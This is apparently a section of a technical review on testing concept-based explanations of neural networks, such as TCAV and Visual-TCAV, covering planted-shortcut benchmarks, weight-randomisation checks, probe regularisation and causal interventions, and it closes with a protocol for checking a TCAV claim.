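### Visual-TCAV

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use integrated gradients to measure a concept's contribution to a single prediction and show where in the picture it arises. Their method works on the grid of a convolutional layer, with all activations set to zero as the baseline:

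1. Compute a difference-of-means CAV and average it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Add up the channels at each position using these weights, and rescale the result to a map from 0 to 1 of where the concept appears.
3. Compute integrated gradients for the class's logit, discard the negative contributions, and scale the rest so that their sum is the logit's rise above the baseline, divided by the largest rise of any class.
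4. Add up these contributions, multiplying each by the map and by its channel's weight, with negative weights set to zero and the largest scaled to 1.

When a network mistook a picture of an ox for a dalmatian, this procedure attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" logit to "spotted". A global score is the average over many pictures, typically 200.

De Santis and colleagues tested the method on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They put a letter in a coloured square on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training pictures, with a different letter for each class, and trained a network on each version. They then measured accuracy on pictures with the wrong letters, which falls if a network relies on the letters. For cucumbers, the attributions to the object and to the misleading "T" closely followed this fall. TCAV gave high scores to both objects and letters in every network trained with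 letters.

Those TCAV scores may describe the slopes correctly, since more of either concept could raise the logit, but they cannot show which concept matters more. The choice of layer may also have affected the scores. De Santis and colleagues computed their attributions in the last convolutional layer. If they used it for TCAV too, with only pooling and a weighted sum after it, each CAV could score only 0 or 1.

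The network trained entirely on pictures with letters classified any picture without a "C" or "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. But it cannot show the network's rule, because it discards negative contributions and the rule depends on a "C" or "T" counting against "zebra".

Visual-TCAV keeps the size of an effect, but correlated concepts can still both get credit for the same effect. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this problem in CAV scores generally. Suppose one channel carries 0.8 of a prediction and has a weight of 1 for "car" and 0.9 for "wheel". Where both concept maps equal 1, the concepts receive 0.8 and 0.72, which add up to more than the whole prediction. De Santis and colleagues warn against adding attributions for this reason. Neither number shows whether the channel responds to cars, wheels or both.

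## Testing explanations on models whose answer is known

For an ordinary network, nobody knows how much a "car" prediction depends on the wheels and how much on the rest of the car, so there is no known answer to check a concept score against. To create one, researchers plant a feature in the training pictures, such as a caption that names the class. They run a separate test to confirm that the network has learned to use the feature, then check whether the explanation gives it a high score. The experiments with timestamps, FunnyBirds and Elements pictures tested CAVs and their directions this way, while those below mostly test the final scores.

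### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues wrote a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They then replaced each caption with a random word, such as "rabbit", with probability *p*, the noise level. At *p* = 0, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab", while at *p* = 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both.

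To find out whether each network used the object or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. High accuracy meant the network could use the object, and low accuracy meant it depended on the caption. They fitted an object CAV using the class's pictures and a caption CAV using pictures in which they shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

For cabs, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise level. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV closely matches the truth.

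Accuracy without captions is a rough stand-in for that truth, because it shows whether the object is enough by itself, not which cue counts for more when both are present. Suppose that each cue adds a fixed amount to the logit of the class it points to:

| Test picture | Object adds 1, caption adds 3 | Object adds 3, caption adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No caption | correct | correct |
| Caption of another class | wrong | correct |

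Both networks classify pictures without captions perfectly, although the first relies mainly on captions. Testing them on pictures with misleading captions reveals the difference. When De Santis and colleagues used misleading letters, TCAV gave high scores to both cues even where accuracy had collapsed. Its scores were therefore consistent with accuracy on images without letters, the weaker standard, but not with accuracy on images with misleading letters, the stricter one.

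We can tell what a network uses from the training data alone only when the noise level *p* is 1, because the captions then carry no information. For lower noise levels, Kim and colleagues had to infer it from how the networks behaved on altered pictures.

The experiment also uses only four networks, and the published comparison plots curves for two of the three classes without reporting a correlation or an error measure. A method that was right for only half of such networks would still pass four independent tests about 6% of the time. The two concepts are also unusually easy to separate. A caption and a cucumber look nothing alike and occupy different pixels, so the example sets are unlikely to mix them up.

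### What people concluded from saliency maps

Kim and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could convey the same information. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed each person maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four pictures and the matching maps, rated the importance of the object and the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence.

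Participants shown the saliency maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the concepts or favoured the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is good evidence that people misread saliency maps, but it doesn't show that they would do better with TCAV. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same study and adds that participants almost always identified the right network from TCAV scores. But Kim and colleagues describe only participants who saw saliency maps, so the later account is not reliable evidence for TCAV.

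De Santis and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the language model GPT-5 as the judge. They used 60 pictures and two networks, one trained without letters and one trained with letters on every picture. GPT-5 picked the more important cue 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM, a saliency method based on a convolutional layer, and 66% with integrated gradients. "Don't know" answers, which made up 15% of the answers for Grad-CAM, counted as wrong. The test favored Visual-TCAV because it gave the judge a separate map and numerical attribution for each cue, while the saliency methods gave it one map for both. The judge could compare two numbers more easily than two regions of a map, regardless of which method was more faithful.

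### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019) replaced the comparison by eye with a measurement in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They built BAM, the dataset of objects pasted into scenes that Schrouff and colleagues later used. It has 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. Been Kim is also the lead author of the TCAV paper.

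Removing the objects reduced the accuracy of a network trained on object labels from 91% to 10%, no better than guessing, while a network trained on scene labels stayed at about 95%. When the scenes were greyed out, only the scene network failed. An explanation should therefore score objects higher in the object network than in the scene network, and the contrast is the difference between the two scores. TCAV had the highest contrast, just ahead of Grad-CAM, but the scale of the scores favours TCAV. Because TCAV counts signs, its score can reach 0 or 1 even when every sensitivity is tiny. The score for a saliency map is the average brightness of the object's region, which is usually well below the maximum, and this limits how large the contrast can be.

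A second test avoids this problem by varying how closely an object is correlated with a scene. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to classify scenes, using pictures in which a dog always appeared in bamboo forests. The number of other scenes with a dog rose from zero for the first network to nine for the last, so the dog went from identifying the bamboo forest to appearing in every scene and carrying no information. They measured how much the dog mattered to each network by removing it from the pictures and recording the fall in accuracy for bamboo forests.

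| Scenes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

TCAV's contrasts had the highest correlation with these falls of any method, again closely followed by Grad-CAM. But the falls form two groups with almost nothing in between, so a score of 1 for the first six networks and 0 for the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with them. The result shows that TCAV can distinguish networks for which the dog is useful from those for which it isn't, but it is weak evidence that the score measures how important the dog is.

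Yang and Kim also averaged the TCAV scores over all layers that passed the significance test. A user who picks one layer may get a less accurate answer.

### Shortcuts that the user has not thought of

In the tests so far, the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user lacks that knowledge. One of their tasks was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They marked the pre-puberty group with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background, and trained a network on each version.

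Their test of reliance was stricter than Kim and colleagues' test. They took unmarked pictures that the network had assigned to other groups, added the mark, and counted how often the prediction switched to pre-puberty. A network counted as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every mark and group.

When Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it, and it did not falsely report such reliance in normal networks. It detected reliance on the blur poorly, even when they tested for it. A blur has no outline or position, so it may be a better model of subtle shortcuts than a tag.

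They then left out the planted marks and computed scores only for medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints. The scores did not differ significantly between networks that relied on the marks and normal networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it means that a reasonable score for "wrist" doesn't show whether a network relies on a hospital tag.

In a further experiment, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of them knew that the network might use shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a network that did:

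| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a saliency method) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the network. Unlike the caption study, this is direct evidence that TCAV can help people find a shortcut. The effect is modest, though, because people with the same warning and method gave a normal network a median of 3, only one point higher than the rejected network.

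### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes another check, which needs no planted feature. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so an explanation that stays the same cannot be describing what it learned. The gradient of *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, for example, is (*w*₁, *w*₂), which changes with the weights. Yang and Kim note that some saliency methods failed this check by producing visually identical maps for trained and random networks.

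*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies the test to saliency maps, but we can use the TCAV formula to predict the result for concepts. Suppose that only a weighted sum with weights *w* follows the chosen layer, and that we replace *w* with random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The CAV *v* stays the same because the layers below haven't changed. The sensitivity *w* · *v* is the same for every input and is positive in about half of the random networks, so the TCAV score is 1 in those networks and 0 in the rest.

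A score of 1 in a random network is therefore correct, because adding stripes does raise that network's "zebra" logit, though only by accident. The average over many random networks should be 0.5, but a user who tries only one could wrongly conclude that TCAV had failed. A score of 1 in such a layer is also weak evidence of learning, since half of all random networks have the same score. Comparing the size of *w* · *v* with its sizes in random networks would be more informative.

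Concept activation regions would fail this check, because randomising the later layers leaves their score exactly the same.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a method can do well simply because random noise makes its explanations differ from one another. An unstable CAV would benefit in this way, so users should compare the change after randomisation with the change between repeated runs on the same network. The paper also shows that randomising from the output downwards barely affects some statistics of the activations, so a good explanation may stay somewhat similar to the original. A score can also depend on the weights and still be wrong. For example, the filter direction that reversed the sign for stripes would pass, because its score uses the network's gradient.

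### Whether the concept is in the picture

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use human labels as the known answer instead of planted features. They tested post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which put CAVs inside a new classifier. The model takes the dot product of a picture's activations with each CAV, giving one value per concept, and a new linear layer predicts the class from these values. For each picture,

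Contribution of a concept to a class = value of the concept in the picture × weight of the concept for the class

The data were the CUB bird photographs and their 112 labelled attributes. Aysel and colleagues propose three measures:

- Importance is the cosine similarity between a concept's weights for the 200 species and the human labels for those species.
- Existence is the share of the concepts with the largest contributions that people had marked as present in the picture.
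- Location is the share of those concepts whose heatmap covers the right part of the bird. The heatmap weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by the CAV, and the brightest region must include the labelled centre of the body part.

The importance scores varied widely, and many were negative. For black eyes, the cosine was −0.63. In correctly classified pictures, the concept with the largest contribution was present only 55% of the time, and the top five 46% of the time. For an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, the top concept was "white throat".

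The location results look poor next to what a randomly placed region of the same size would achieve:

| Share of the picture in the bright region | Top concept located correctly | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

Two of these measures can penalise a correct explanation. Adding the same number to a concept's weight for every species raises all the logits equally, so no prediction changes. But if nearly every species has black eyes, this could turn that concept's cosine from close to 1 to close to −1. The existence measure can go wrong because a negative value times a negative weight is a positive contribution, so "white throat" could favour the redstart because the throat is not white. Aysel and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

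The location measure has a different limit because it tests the concept detector, not the model's reliance on the concept. The heatmap depends on the activations and the CAV but not on the weights that connect the concept to a species. If we set all the weights for "grey leg" to zero, the model would ignore legs completely, yet the heatmap for that concept would match the human labels of the leg's location exactly as well as before.

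A bad heatmap is still a reason to doubt the CAV. For one nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird, so the vector probably represents much more than legs. A high score could be correct for that vector but mislead a reader who takes the label "grey leg" literally. Aysel and colleagues describe the measures as sanity checks on whether the model identifies concepts correctly.

### From planted shortcuts to real concepts

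Testing a method on a planted feature can disprove a claim about it. If TCAV misses a blur that reliably switches the prediction, it doesn't detect every strong influence. This result applies only to the set-up tested, including the layer and the way of fitting the CAV, so TCAV might detect the blur with another set-up. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on their simple pictures will probably fail on harder ones, but they say success doesn't guarantee that it will work on natural images.

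Success with planted features carries over poorly to most concepts people care about, because those concepts are different in kind. A planted tag is either present or absent, looks the same every time, and appears in pictures that are otherwise unchanged, so researchers can produce as many clean examples as they like. Perceived gender in photographs, or dishonesty in the text of a large language model, comes in degrees and occurs alongside many other things. Its direction in the network's activations may also vary from input to input, and no one can add it to an input and be sure that nothing else has changed.

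Tests with planted shortcuts would be more informative if they imitated the user's problem. Someone who suspects that a medical network uses a faint scanner artefact could plant similar artefacts of varying strength, fit CAVs with the same number of examples as in the real analysis, and count misses and false alarms. This would show how strong a shortcut has to be before TCAV finds it. But planting a shortcut requires retraining, so the error rates would describe a slightly different network from the one the user wants to explain.

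## Testing use by changing the concept and watching the output

A user can find out whether a network uses a concept by changing the concept and recording how the output changes. This requires no planted shortcut or retraining, so the result describes the same network the user wants to explain.

In the earlier network with three units, a probe could read a concept perfectly from a unit that the downstream network ignores. Changing a unit's value and watching the output can reveal whether the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two units, *a*₁ and *a*₂, that are both 1 for pictures with stripes and 0 for pictures without, and the zebra logit is 2*a*₂. A probe can detect stripes perfectly from either unit, but changing *a*₁ alone never changes the prediction.

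### Four kinds of intervention

Let *v* be a direction of length 1, such as a CAV, and let *a* be the activation for some input. The user can intervene in four ways:

- Removing the direction replaces *a* with *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v*. The activation's value along *v* becomes zero, and everything perpendicular to *v* stays the same.
- Adding the direction, also called steering, replaces *a* with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the size of the step.
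- Swapping takes a base input and a source input and gives the base the source's value along *v*. The new activation is *a*(base) + [*v* · *a*(source) − *v* · *a*(base)]*v*.
- Editing the input changes the concept in the picture or text itself and runs the whole network again.

In the small case, a striped picture has activation (1, 1) and an unstriped one has (0, 0). The table shows the change in the logit for three directions, each of which perfectly separates striped from unstriped pictures.

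| Intervention | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Difference of means, (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction from a striped picture | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Add the direction to an unstriped picture, α = 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Swap a striped picture's value into an unstriped one | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Painting out the stripes lowers the logit by 2, whichever direction the user has fitted.

Unlike TCAV's derivative, a full-sized step along the CAV shows how large the effect is and whether it saturates. But removing, adding and swapping all rely on *v*, so they can only show that the network responds to that direction. If the vector for stripes is partly a vector for grass, all three will measure their combined effect. Editing the input tests the concept without using the vector.

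Researchers have used removal in this way since at least 2021, when Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing. They removed the information a probe had found in a language model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that how well a probe detects a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on that property.

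### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the average effect of editing the input as

Causal concept effect = E[*y* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*y* | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *y* is the predicted probability of the class, *C* is 1 if the concept is present, and E is the average over pictures. The "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Without it, the formula would compare pictures that happen to show the concept with pictures that don't, and the result would include the effects of whatever else tends to appear with the concept.

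They measured the effect in pictures they could edit exactly. Some networks classified bars as horizontal or vertical, with the colour red as the concept. Others distinguished bathrooms from showers, with an object pasted into the scene as the concept. They varied how often each class showed the concept during training, which produced networks that relied on it to different degrees.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | Same comparison without editing | TCAV score |
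|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

Although 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network learned not to use colour. Colour had zero causal effect on the output, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

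Most rows of the table are weaker evidence against TCAV than they seem. A TCAV score of 0.94 and a causal effect of 0.33 can both be correct, because TCAV counts how many inputs have a positive directional derivative and ignores its size. The networks with an effect of zero are better evidence, although a predicted probability can stay close to 1 even when the logit changes.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted TCAV's results, and confounded example sets could explain how. If the red and green examples came from the same biased pictures, 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones were horizontal. The CAV would then include 0.8 times the shift for horizontal, and that component alone could produce a score of 1.

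### Why accurate probes can favour unused directions

In the small case, nothing in the data favours *a*₁ over *a*₂. Emneby and colleagues show that in practice the fitting method can favour directions that the network doesn't use. They study regression probes, which predict a continuous quantity *t* from the activation. The unregularised version minimises only the squared error, while ridge regression adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to this error.

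The calculation is simplest along the activations' principal components, perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated with one another. Each component's weight *w* can then be calculated separately. Let *zⱼ* be the value of example *j* along one component, with the averages of *z* and *t* subtracted. The probe minimises

Σ (*w zⱼ* − *tⱼ*)² + λ*w*²

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples, *n*, gives

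*w* = cov(*z*, *t*) / (var(*z*) + λ/*n*)

Even if the component is unrelated to *t*, their covariance in a sample of size *n* is typically about σ(*z*)σ(*t*)/√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation. Without a penalty, dividing this by the component's variance gives a weight of about σ(*t*)/(σ(*z*)√*n*), which grows without limit as σ(*z*) approaches zero.

For example, take *n* = 8000, σ(*t*) = 1 and λ = 10,000:

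| Component | σ(*z*) | Covariance with *t* | Weight, no penalty | Weight, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to *t* | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated to *t* | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| Correlation of 0.3 with *t* | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

Without a penalty, the probe gives its largest weight to the low-variance, unrelated component. That component varies so little that even a weight of 1.1 adds only about 0.01 to the probe's predictions. But the probe's direction now lies mostly along that component, so a step in this direction mostly changes something unrelated to *t*.

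Emneby and colleagues tested this in two networks. The first is a small transformer that predicts symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits symbols. The best prediction depends only on how probable each state is, given the symbols so far, so one can calculate exactly how the output should change when these probabilities change. The researchers used probes to read the three probabilities from the activations, and steered the activations through each probe towards new probabilities.

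The second network is the language model Llama-2-7B. The researchers gave it the names of people born between 1900 and 1999, followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year to 8,000 such prompts, using the activation at the last token of the name. They then replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with a second person's. If the model uses the direction, its answer should move towards the second person's decade.

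The comparison method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the outcomes of the swaps. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after an intervention and the correct output.

| Network | Direction | Reading error | Intervention loss | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
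| Small transformer | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the probe with the lowest reading error had almost no effect on the output. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The square root of the loss gives a typical error of 3.7 decades for this probe, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for DAS, so even the best direction moved the answer only part of the way.

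A combination of components could have an effect even if no single component does. To rule this out, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest weights in the unregularised Llama probe and found no direction that moved the answer. They also checked that ridge regression doesn't simply pick whatever varies most. The variance along the ridge direction was 3.83, and the direction put little weight on a component with a variance of 25,570.

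Testing on new examples reveals the bad probe in Llama-2-7B but not in the small transformer. In Llama-2-7B, the unregularised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's barely changed. In the small transformer, the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on new sequences, but steering with it still had no effect.

The formula applies exactly to a CAV fitted by least squares to labels of 0 and 1. As λ grows, this CAV turns from the filter direction towards the pattern direction. The result is only suggestive for support vector machines and logistic regression, because the theory covers regression probes. The numbers come from one language model and one concept, with about twice as many examples as dimensions. TCAV users usually have far fewer examples than dimensions.

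In Llama-2-7B, the intervention loss fell as the penalty λ increased but rose again at larger values, so the experiments don't show that the pattern direction is best. Emneby and colleagues also used interventions to choose λ, so a user who tunes it for accuracy instead may get a worse direction.

### Detecting and steering at the same side effect

One direction can seem to steer better than another only because it disturbs the network more. To control for this, Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions between the filter and the mean difference at step sizes that produced the same average change in a language model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences from Wikipedia.

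The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of concept and model, the best direction for detecting the concept was closer to the filter than the best direction for steering was. The best detectors ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the detector whose penalty equaled the average variance within the classes had only 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

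For sentiment, the direction that best detected the concept steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. This advantage shrank or disappeared when fitting and steering used the same kind of text. The general ordering was more stable and held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

The ordering probably applies to CAVs too, because the concepts are yes-or-no and the mean difference is a common CAV. It also agrees with Pahde and colleagues' finding that pattern CAVs are better for removing shortcuts from image networks. The effect sizes are only suggestive for TCAV, because Sadeghi and Becker measured outputs that nearly restate the concept, such as positive words for sentiment, whereas TCAV usually relates a concept to a different class. They also calculated their directions by formula instead of training classifiers.

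### Splitting a probe into features

Tiwari and colleagues analyzed a single probe direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. They instructed a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer wrongly when judging whether statements were true or false. They obtained the probe by regressing the activations on the truth of the statement, so it is essentially a pattern CAV.

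They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by the average gradient of the model's answer with respect to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False".

| What they removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
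| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's readings | 17.6% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

In a separate comparison, removing the whole probe direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a probe's weights doesn't identify the features the model uses. But the set in the fourth row did almost as well as the whole direction, and it was selected without using the model's answers, based on both how active each feature was and how well it aligned with the probe. An aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little to either the probe or the answer.

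The weak result for gradients matters for TCAV because its score depends on a gradient. A feature can have a large gradient while inactive, in which case removing it changes nothing.

The random control in this experiment is weak because most random features are inactive too. Comparing the aligned features with those high in both rankings is a better control. The aligned features accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length and those high in both rankings for only 5.7%, yet removing the aligned ones switched fewer answers. The study covers only one model and one layer. The gap was also smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the features high in both rankings switched 12.2% of answers, while removing an equal number that only the probe ranked highly switched 8.5%.

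Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation between the features behind a toxicity probe's score and those behind the next word in the smaller model Gemma-2-2B. Removing features that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 103 to 41 without changing any of the model's next words. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's average score at 102. But the next word often has little to do with toxicity. For example, after quoting an insult, a report may continue with the word "removed". The result therefore doesn't show that toxicity has no effect on whether the model refuses a request. A TCAV claim is about a particular class, so an intervention that tests it has to measure that class's logit.

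A failed attempt to steer a model is also weak evidence that it ignores the concept. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. Near the end of a solution, probes predicted well whether the answer would be correct. But adding the probe directions, mean differences or specially optimised vectors didn't reliably produce more correct answers. In one of the better results, 5 of 256 answers improved and 4 got worse.

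Steering did change solution length and the amount of backtracking. A signal that the search is going well could affect when the model stops searching, even if it doesn't help the model find the right numbers.

### When the intervention itself misleads

An intervention can produce an activation that no input produces, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. The simplest cause is too large a step. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added concept vectors to models that describe pictures. A vector at its natural length often made the model mention the concept, but at five times that length, the success rate collapsed in the last layers. Removing a direction can cause the same problem, because a value of zero along *v* may be far from the values that real inputs produce.

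Swapping limits this risk because the new value along *v* comes from a real input, but the activation as a whole may still be unnatural. Suppose the small case has a third unit, where *a*₃ is 0 for every picture, and the logit is 2*a*₂ + 4*a*₃. The direction (0.71, 0, 0.71) separates striped from unstriped pictures perfectly. Swapping a striped picture's value along it into an unstriped picture changes the activation from (0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The logit rises by 2, exactly as it would if someone painted stripes on the picture. But stripes normally affect the logit only through *a*₂, which the swap leaves at 0.

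Makelov and colleagues, whom Emneby and colleagues cite, warn about dormant pathways of this kind. The direction combines a unit that carries the concept but has no effect on the output with a unit that has an effect but never varies. Swapping the units one at a time reveals the problem. Neither swap changes the output, because *a*₁ has no effect on it and *a*₃ has the same value in both pictures. With unlimited examples, a difference of means gives *a*₃ a weight of zero, which avoids the problem. Directions trained for their effect on the output, such as those from DAS, are more vulnerable.

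Moving activations far enough in any direction may change the output, so users also need to compare the CAV with random directions. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Steering towards "unknown" also corrected 11, 3 and 3% of wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right, but random directions corrected 6, 6 and 9%. Without this comparison, the corrections could have looked like evidence that steering helps models recall facts.

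Steps along random directions should be the same size as the step along the CAV, as they are at every position in the text in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026). Even then, a random direction may mostly point where activations hardly vary and the network hardly responds. CAVs that separate two random sets of examples, or that represent unrelated concepts, make a stricter comparison.

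Testing units one at a time can miss a cause when one unit backs up another. Suppose the logit in the small case is 2 · max(*a*₁, *a*₂), which a ReLU network can compute. Setting either unit to 0 in a striped picture leaves the logit at 2, which suggests that the network uses neither unit. Setting both to 0 lowers the logit to 0. Editing the stripes out of the picture has the same effect, because it removes the concept from every unit that carries it. Tiwari and colleagues cite Canby and colleagues, who call for interventions that are complete, meaning they remove all of the concept, and selective, meaning they leave other information intact.

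Deng and colleagues may have seen a backup mechanism. When they subtracted the vector for an object, the models mentioned the object much less, but the logit for its name rose by roughly 14 to 18. They suggest that the models compensate by attending more to the picture, where the object is still visible, but acknowledge inferring this from the models' behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the subtraction pushed the activations outside their usual range. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

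Editing the input avoids these problems but may change more than the concept. For example, it is hard to change a doctor in a photograph from male to female without also changing the clothes or posture. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model on the classifier's training pictures and used it to produce pairs of pictures that should differ only in the concept. One version of the method generated both pictures from scratch and estimated an effect of 0.44, when the true value was 0.39. Another started from a real picture and estimated 0.04 for the same network.

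Two checks are recommended for this kind of test. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have none. In a network that recognises coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and changing the random label had an effect of 0.003. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the edits are right, because a generator trained on biased pictures may still add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. The test should also include a sham edit, such as repainting a similar area without changing the concept.

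### Comparing the vector with the real concept

Paired inputs also show how much of a concept's natural effect the vector reproduces. Deng and colleagues measure this with a faithfulness ratio. They take pairs of pictures with and without a concept, and compute

Faithfulness ratio = total rise in the logit from adding the vector to the pictures without the concept / total rise in the logit from using the pictures with the concept instead

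The vector is the average difference between the activations of the two pictures, and the logit is for the concept's name. A ratio of 1 means adding the vector has the same total effect as the real concept. Across six models, the ratios ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 for objects, styles and emotions, and from 0.78 to 0.88 for abstract concepts such as justice.

A ratio near 1 doesn't establish that the vector represents only the intended concept. If the downstream network is linear and the user computes the ratio on the same pairs that produced the vector, the average of the individual effects equals the effect of the average difference, so the ratio is 1 whatever the pairs differ in. In that case, if every picture of a cat also shows a sofa, the vector mixes cats with sofas and the ratio is still 1. The pairs for abstract concepts were separate photographs of opposites, such as peace and war,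 and these photographs differ in many other ways.

The totals can also hide errors for individual pictures. If the real concept raises the logit by 3 in one pair and 1 in another, while the vector raises it by 1 and 3, the ratio is again 1. It's better to use new pairs and compare the two changes picture by picture.

### A protocol for checking a TCAV claim

Suppose a user finds a high, significant TCAV score for stripes in the class "zebra". The following steps test whether the network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

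1. Turn the score into a prediction that could fail, either that stronger stripes would raise the zebra logit or that removing the stripes would lower it.
2. Choose new pictures of the class, perhaps 100, and edit the stripes in each. Make a sham edit of similar size in a copy of each picture. The effect of stripes on a picture is the change in its logit after the first edit minus the change after the sham edit.
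3. Record how far each edit moved the activation along the CAV, again subtracting the effect of the sham edit. Then move the original activation by that amount along the CAV alone, and compare the change in the logit with the effect of stripes on that picture.
4. Repeat the third step with steps of the same size along CAVs that separate two random sets and along CAVs for unrelated concepts. The CAV for stripes should reproduce the effect of the edits clearly better than these do.
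5. Fit a new CAV to different pictures of stripes and repeat the test, then do the same in another layer.

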